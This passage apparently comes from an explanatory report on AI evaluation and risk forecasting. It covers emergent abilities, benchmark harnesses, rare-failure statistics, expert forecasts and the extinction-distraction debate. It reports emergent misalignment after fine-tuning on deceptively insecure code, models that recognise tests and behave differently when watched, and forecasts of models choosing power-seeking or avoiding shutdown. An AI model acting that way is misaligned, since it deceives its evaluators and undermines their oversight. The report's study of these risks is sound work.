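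Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual progress look like a jump. If a question has two options and the test counts only the one to which the model assigns the higher probability, the model's score goes from zero to a full point when the probability it assigns to the right answer rises from 49% to 51%.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under one of two scoring rules, multiple choice or an exact match with the correct answer. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the scores rose smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. Their formula is a simplification because it treats steps as independent, which they rarely are. An early mistake can ruin everything after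 it, or the model may correct it.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring by exact match can hide gradual progress, but they doubted that this fully explained the sudden improvements. Later work supports that doubt. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer, which can change gradually, and still found sudden improvement on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

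### Why gradual progress can still do sudden harm

Partial credit makes sense for studying how models improve, but often only the complete result matters. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that Wei defended the original findings by arguing that the answer to a sum is either right or wrong.

The same is true of a cyberattack. Taking over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, requires 32 steps. If a model had to get every step right at the first attempt, and each was equally hard, 90% reliability per step would give it a 3% chance of success. At 98%, the chance would be 52%. The company's security team would see a sudden change, although the model's reliability per step had risen by only eight percentage points.

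The jump can happen even without a better model. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and its developer adds a tool that detects a failed step and lets the agent try once more. Its success rate rises to 96% per step, and from 11% to 66% on a ten-step task.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation lets developers predict some jumps. If they know that a dangerous task has ten steps, they can test each step separately. If the error rate per step then halves with every generation, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%, they can expect the success rate on the whole task to rise from 11% to 35%, 60% and 78%. This works only if they know the steps in advance and the trend continues. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are still unpredictable in the sense that nobody can say which measures will suddenly improve, or when.

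### Jumps inside the model

Some jumps in ability seem to come from the way models learn. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a set of small open models. They had ten versions of each of five model sizes, with different random starting values, and saved copies of each version from many points in training. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that the model had already seen once.

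The probability that a model gave to the correct number stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply. Because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, the scoring rule can't explain this jump. Its timing varied randomly among models of the same size, though larger models learned the task earlier on average. Some versions at the smaller sizes never learned it, but all ten with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did.

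The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on when it predicts the next one. Before the jump, the relevant parts of the model spread their attention almost evenly over the sequence, and afterwards they focused on the previous number and the number to copy. When the researchers gave the model saved just before the jump the attention patterns from just after it, this change alone recovered most of the improvement. That is good evidence that the obstacle was learning which tokens to attend to. The models were tiny by current standards and the tasks were simple, so it is unclear how many of frontier models' abilities arise in the same way.

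*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also found that chance plays a large role. The researchers trained many models of the same size to add, then tested them on longer numbers than those used in training. The models split into one group that did well and another that did badly. Progress with size could therefore look smooth or sudden, depending on which models one compared.

Chance matters because a developer usually trains only one model of the largest size. Suppose 20% of small models and 80% of large ones learn a skill. A developer who trains one of each has a 64% chance of finding the skill only in the large one, and may wrongly conclude that it requires a large model. Someone else's small model could then have the skill and be more dangerous than expected.

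### Attempts to predict the next ability

Snell and colleagues tried to predict an ability while all the available models were still guessing. They used fine-tuning, which is additional training on examples of one task. Fine-tuning brings the ability out in weaker models, and more examples bring it out in weaker models still. The researchers measured the loss E at which the ability first appeared after training on D examples, and fitted the curve

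E = k × (log D)^α + C

They then set D to the handful of examples that a user might include in a prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning. This worked well on four standard benchmarks, in some cases for models trained with up to four times as much computing power as those the researchers had used. Such predictions are useful but don't reach very far ahead. The GPT-3 model that got 80% of three-digit sums right took about 13 times as much computing power to train as the one that got 8%.

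Another way to forecast a model's abilities is to measure how well it predicts an expert's solution. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's crucial steps when given the steps before them. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested 80 such measures, including how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses. They used a combination of these measures to rank 18 models on difficult reasoning tests that had played no part in choosing the combination. The ranking's average correlation with the true one was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by ordinary loss. They also used such measures to predict a model's later accuracy from early stages of its training, over an 18-fold range of computing power, with about half the error of other methods.

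Extending a trend is often an unreliable way to predict how a stronger model will perform on a particular task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others it jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got worse as the loss improved. The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. One common-sense test gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in other ways. Lourie, Hu and Cho relied on two existing collections of models and think that better methods might make prediction easier.

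All these methods require someone to choose a task first, and Patel and colleagues' method also needs a written solution. The methods can help a developer who worries about a particular skill, such as finding security holes, but they can't produce a list of everything the next model will be able to do.

### Benchmarks that models outgrow

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions, so they must explore, work out the goal and plan their moves. People can solve all of the games, but the best score by a leading AI model at release was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

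Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. With a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between moves and compressed long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. Many reports compared that with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the comparison to 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large jump. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

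Harnesses can also hide what an existing model can do. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. With OpenAI's own harness, Sol completed all six levels. OpenAI benefits from high scores, but the difference matters for safety whichever harness is fairer. If a developer tests for a dangerous skill with an unsuitable harness, a customer who uses better settings may be the first to discover that the model has it.

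The scores don't explain why the models improved so quickly. Later models had more training, and their developers knew what the benchmark looked like and could have prepared for it. Rapid progress on these games therefore doesn't guarantee equally rapid progress on other unfamiliar tasks.

Other tests have become too easy for the strongest models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. If the model completes most of even the longest tasks, that point lies beyond the data, so the estimate depends mainly on the shape of the curve METR chose. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's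 current tasks.

In January METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. In March METR noted that none took more than 30 hours and that its horizon estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so a horizon of 12 hours could be anything from six to 24. Fitting other reasonable curves to the data would lower recent models' horizons for 50% success by up to 35% and raise the horizons for 80% success by up to 100%. To find out whether an agent can do a month's work, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person a month, and the models might improve again before it had built and checked those tasks.

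### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers can also misjudge how a model will behave. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Nature* later published a version of the work.

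In the study's controls, models that learned to write secure code didn't change in this way, so fine-tuning on code alone can't explain the effect. The effect also didn't appear when the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had requested it for a computer security class. The models seem to have learned something more general from the deceptive examples than how to write bad code, perhaps a tendency to act against the user. A developer who tested such a model only on programming would have missed most of the problem.

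A related difficulty is that people can ask a language model about anything. Ganguli and colleagues point out that some of its abilities stay unknown until someone happens to give it the right input. A company built the game AI Dungeon by fine-tuning GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss any subject, which in effect gave them access to all of GPT-3. The company could have tested thousands of ordinary fantasy scenes without discovering this.

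### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Even when developers know which failure to look for, it may be too rare to find. Suppose a model fails in a fraction r of all uses. The chance that n independent tests reveal no failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, one sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

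After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below about 0.03%. But at that rate, a billion uses would lead to 300,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the developer can't tell from these tests. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

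More capable systems make this problem worse because people use them more and a single failure can do more damage. An agent that deletes a hospital's records in one task out of 10,000 does far more harm than a system that gets a birthday wrong equally often.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate a query's elicitation probability, which is how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to it. This provides more information than recording only whether the model gave one. A query that the model refuses 99,999 times out of 100,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 0.001%.

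A few unusual queries account for much of the risk. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers found that, for large n, it approximately follows the rule

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

They estimate the two constants, C and k, from the ten most dangerous queries in a test, then extend the curve to more queries than they have tried. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01%. The simplest forecast extends a curve through only these two points.

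| One query in | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

None of the developer's 1,000 test queries would normally produce a harmful answer, but the developer should expect at least one person among a million users to send a query that produces a harmful answer about once in 15 attempts.

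Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also report a figure of 72% across several combinations of test size and number of later queries. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Some forecasts missed by much more, because the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

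The researchers also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off. They varied the instructions a company might give the model, for example to act as a sales or medical assistant. The average error in the worst case was about five percentage points, but a model may behave differently as an agent than its answers suggest.

The largest extrapolation they tested was a thousandfold, and going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would be a millionfold. They also assumed that later queries resemble the test queries. Attackers violate this assumption by looking for queries that work and sharing them. Ordinary users violate it too, by giving a more capable model tasks that nobody gave its predecessor.

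### When a model recognises a test

Both the 95% bound and the forecasts hold only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Capable models may be able to recognize a test from clues such as an invented company with no other customers, a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave, or a password left in plain sight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, seem to have known that someone was scoring them.

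Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them. Out of 10,000 tests, only 100 show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. If none of the 10,000 produces a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in real use is about 3%, rather than the 0.03% it would be if the model had recognised none of the tests. In a billion uses, a 3% rate would mean 30 million failures. The developer doesn't know what share of tests the model recognised, so the true limit could be higher.

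This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. If its training rewarded caution in many artificial-looking scenarios, it may have learned to be cautious in such scenarios. Recognizing a test could also make a model behave worse, because one that believes nothing is at stake might do something it wouldn't do to a real company.

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers make test queries more like real ones by building them from past conversations or by releasing a model to a small group of users first. Past conversations are less helpful for agents with new abilities, because nobody has yet asked an agent to do what only the new model can do. Without giving an agent access to a power station, it is also hard to test realistically whether it would sabotage one.

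### Harms that nobody tests for

A test must define what counts as a failure. In Jones and colleagues' method, someone has to write a rule that sorts outputs into harmful and harmless, and the forecast covers only the outputs that rule counts as harmful. More tests of the health software's cost predictions, for example, would have made the hospital more confident in it without revealing its bias against Black patients.

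Developers can widen the search by inviting outsiders with different expertise, or by having other AI systems look for unusual behaviour. Monitoring after release can catch some of what the search misses, if the harm shows up in the records and someone looks for it. A slow loss of skill among doctors who rely on a model's diagnoses, for example, wouldn't appear in the model's records, because every diagnosis might be correct.

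Some harms arise only when several systems interact. Suppose two shops sell the same rare book for about $20 and use software to set prices. One program always charges 1% less than its rival, and the other charges 25% more because its shop has better reviews. Either program would work sensibly next to a human competitor, so a shop that tested only its own program would find nothing wrong. But each time both programs adjust, the price rises by almost 24%, and after twenty rounds the book costs about $1,400.

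Language model agents can interact in far more ways than pricing programs, because they can write to one another, divide up work and pass on mistakes. A group of 1,200 agents, about as many as took part in the Hugging Face test, contains 719,400 possible pairs, too many for anyone to test. Researchers can instead simulate many agents together and watch for trouble. Simulations work well for studying how agents affect each other, but they are much less reliable when the agents' behaviour depends on millions of people, because those people will change their own behaviour once they know what the agents do.

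## Expert forecasts and setting priorities when they disagree

When tests and simulations can't settle how dangerous stronger systems will be, governments have to rely on people's judgement. Most forecasts come from AI experts and superforecasters, people who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. The two groups often disagree, and the experts disagree even more among themselves.

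### When experts expect general AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system would have to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the person's cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

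The year 2050 is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

and it passes 50% only some time between 2050 and 2065.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The date had been 2061 in the first survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. This standard is higher than the institute's definition of AGI because it includes physical work, but the date is eight years earlier than the institute's.

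When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two dates should be close, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents have no settled forecast and react to the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting* (2026) notes a gap of more than 69 years in an earlier round, and warns that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

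AI Impacts received replies from about 10% of the researchers it contacted. The survey probably also included too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences it drew on, and their views may differ. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than people at the frontier laboratories. Laboratory staff have seen unreleased models, but people who expect explosive progress may also be more likely to join a laboratory.

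The AI Futures Project published a much more specific forecast in 2025, the scenario *AI 2027*, which describes how AI could take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. When the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been slower than predicted. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its expected dates slightly earlier. One milestone in its model is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The original model dated this milestone using METR's time horizons, which have become unreliable for the strongest systems. The project's November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Unlike most forecasts about superintelligence,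 this one can be checked by the end of 2027.

### How past forecasts have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They made forecasts and debated them in several stages over four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The experts considered extinction from AI much more likely than the superforecasters did.

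Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. One such surprise proves little, because events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance still happen about once in 43 times. But in most of the later surprises, AI has also progressed faster than forecast.

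For example, the median expert in the institute's first panel report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year if spread evenly over 15 years. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of these problems, and the proof that Alpöge produced with Claude appeared about a year after the report.

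In the spring 2026 survey, the panel also predicted METR's time horizon for 80% success. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If it doubled every six months from the May figure, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

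Superforecasters' views have been moving closer to the experts'. The institute asked both groups to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by half.

All of this suggests that both groups have tended to underestimate how quickly AI improves, but the boldest predictions aren't necessarily right. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted far less progress than the heads of AI companies do when they say superintelligence is imminent. Actual progress could fall between the two.

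### What a 10% risk can mean

AI Impacts also asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

The figure of 10% has turned up elsewhere, but for quite different events. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) The MIT AI Risk Initiative surveyed more than 270 experts about a much smaller catastrophe, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

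| Estimate from | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No deadline | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Five years, without more safeguards | 10% |

Carlsmith's comparison with Hurricane Katrina suggests that a single bad hurricane could exceed the $100 billion in the last row. Someone could therefore accept the estimate in that row and still think extinction extremely unlikely.

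Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that such percentages give scientific authority to a claim with no data behind it. Agreement among AI systems doesn't add data either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to an AI Impacts survey question. The models were probably trained on text about the surveys, so their answers aren't independent of them.

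### Why a good record on benchmarks isn't enough

It would be convenient if we could find out who predicts benchmarks best and then trust the same people about extinction. But forecasters can learn from benchmarks because results arrive every few months. Extinction offers no such feedback. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 10% chance over the next decade, another gives it 0.1%, and you consider them equally credible. If everyone is still alive ten years later, the odds in favour of the second forecaster are

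0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11 to 1

You should then give the second forecaster a 53% chance of having been closer to the truth, barely more than before.

A forecast of whether AI will win a mathematics medal depends mostly on how capable it is, while a forecast of catastrophe also depends on the system's goals and how people respond to early failures. Someone who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated the precautions people will take. In Carlsmith's calculation, the risk of catastrophe stays below 10% even if people are certain to build advanced systems.

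A reader of Hanania's essay points out that forecasters who aren't very worried about disaster may expect strict regulation to prevent it. If so, their low estimates aren't an argument against regulation, because they depend on it.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, makes a more basic objection. She told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that one can prove or disprove them. Researchers can partly meet this demand by predicting intermediate steps, such as whether a model will resist shutdown in a realistic test, but they can't run an experiment on extinction itself.

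Expert judgement can still be useful when statistics are lacking. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) recalls the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. Neither group had many launches to go on. The shuttle fleet eventually lost two of 135 flights, close to the engineers' estimate. However, the engineers knew the machine they were judging, while experts on superintelligence are judging something nobody has built yet.

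### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the problem this uncertainty creates for policymakers an evidence dilemma. They may impose unnecessary measures if they act before the evidence is clear, but may act too late if they wait. Consulting experts won't resolve the dilemma, because forecasts differ. In a pilot study cited in the report, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that progress in the next few years would compress six years' worth of advances into two, while superforecasters gave 8%.

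Policymakers don't always need to know who is right. A measure is worth its cost C if

p × e × L > C

where p is the probability of a catastrophe, e is the share of that risk the measure removes, and L is the loss. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a measure would halve its probability. The table uses the three quartiles of the AI Impacts survey as values of p.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss prevented | Worth $10 billion? | Worth $1 trillion? |
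|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 billion | Yes | No |
| 10% | $500 billion | Yes | No |
| 25% | $1.25 trillion | Yes | Yes |

All three would support the cheap measure and disagree only about the expensive one. The AI Impacts survey shows a similar pattern. 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, but when asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The incidents of 2026 may have changed minds, but the two surveys also used different questions.

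Waiting can be the better choice if a clear warning is likely to come in time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a $10 trillion catastrophe is on its way, and a measure costing $100 billion would halve its probability. Acting now has an expected benefit of $500 billion, or $400 billion after costs. A government that waits pays only if a warning comes, but it loses the benefit if the catastrophe comes first. With a probability w of a timely warning, and no false alarms, waiting is worth

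10% × w × ($5,000 billion − $100 billion) = w × $490 billion

This exceeds $400 billion only if w is above 82%. If the danger has only a 3% chance of being real, waiting is better whenever w is above 34%. Sudden jumps in ability, and models that can detect testing, make a timely warning less likely. Governments can make such a warning more likely at little cost by requiring companies to report incidents and to let outsiders examine unreleased models.

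Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. The comparison is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as one "flight" of an AI system.

One objection to Price's rule is that a big enough imagined disaster would justify forbidding almost anything. Price replies that we should listen mainly to warnings from experts, and that the probabilities leading AI researchers give are far from tiny. His rule supports investigating a risk and taking cheap precautions more clearly than it supports any particular expensive measure, which could have serious dangers of its own.

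### The distraction argument

Some critics think talk of extinction does harm by drawing attention away from the problems AI already causes. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards it as a diversion by people who are heavily invested in AI companies. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* compared it to a magician's sleight of hand, and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit based in Berlin, and writers at Brookings have raised similar concerns. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords also warned policymakers against being distracted by exaggerated fears, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

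As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, its premises are that talk of existential risk has four effects and that these effects distract from real harms. The table gives their main reply to each claimed effect.

| Claimed effect | Reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry |
| Technology executives dominate the policy debate | They already had the power and money to do so, as executives in the tobacco and energy industries did |
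| Companies steer the debate towards future risks | Companies also respond to present harms: Google took Gemini's image generation offline after biased results |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They also doubt that the effects, even if real, would cause much distraction, because attention isn't a fixed quantity and rules for present systems may also reduce future risks. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that there could be some trade-offs.

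Their replies show that the claimed effects aren't universal, but a few examples can't show how common they are. California's record has also changed, because in 2025 the same governor signed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models and another on companion chatbots. This still supports Swoboda and colleagues more than their opponents, since the state legislated on both concerns in the same year. One of the paper's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so readers may want more independent evidence.

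### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the psychological side of the argument that talk of existential risk draws attention away from current harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

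Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years and how serious each would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings relative to the control group. An asterisk marks an effect that isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, three or four of the 69 hypotheses would be expected to look significant by chance.

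| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without consistently making them less worried about bias, false information or job loss. The best evidence of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it, but the samples differed: half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. In every group of Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

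AI researchers can also hold both concerns. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% considered AI making false information easier to spread a substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio reports that in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

Hoes and Gilardi's result does not refute the distraction argument, although the essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats it as a refutation. Participants saw a few headlines once and rated each danger separately, so they never had to choose between them. A legislator who considers two problems equally serious may still have time for only one bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory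 attention.

People who fear extinction may also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, argue that warnings of extinction haven't led to sustained public action. They find that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

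### Budgets and laws

The evidence on institutions is much thinner. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement, and that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding as concern about extinction grew. Search data also showed steady or growing interest in AI ethics. But growth doesn't rule out distraction, because work on these problems might have grown more without the concern about extinction. If funding for research on bias rises from $10 million to $12 million but would otherwise have reached $15 million, it has lost $3 million. Researchers could estimate such a loss by comparing how other AI work changed at funders or legislatures that took up existential risk at different times.

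How much reducing present harms competes with reducing existential risk depends on the measures chosen. Outside access to records helps with both. It let Obermeyer and colleagues discover the bias in the health software and METR examine how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Better hospital security protects patients from both criminals and runaway AI agents. If Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is right, reducing present harms also reduces existential risk, which would give both camps a reason to support the same programmes.

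Other measures help mainly with one concern. Removing bias and toxic language from training data, which Swoboda and colleagues mention, may do little to prevent an existential catastrophe. Testing whether a model can help a novice grow a virus doesn't help a job applicant wrongly rejected by software. A law that covers only the largest models would reach the developers most likely to build a superintelligence, but would probably miss the program that ranked patients by cost. California's governor similarly argued in his veto that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

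Some measures that address one concern make the other harder to address. Open-weight models let independent researchers look for bias without a company's permission, but they also let attackers remove the safeguards. Banning the release of the most capable ones would make both misuse and outside research harder. A government could reduce the conflict by giving approved researchers access to closed models, though it would have to decide whom to approve.

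When money is short, one advantage of working on present harms is that funders can check whether a remedy worked. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure how much the new label reduced the health software's bias, but no comparable figure exists for a catastrophe that didn't happen. Still, a funder who pays only for measurable results would neglect the prevention of rare disasters altogether. One way to avoid this is to fund programs that address both present harms and catastrophic risks first, then divide the rest according to how much harm each additional dollar is likely to prevent. People who disagree about the probabilities will still disagree about that division, but it will involve a smaller part of the budget.
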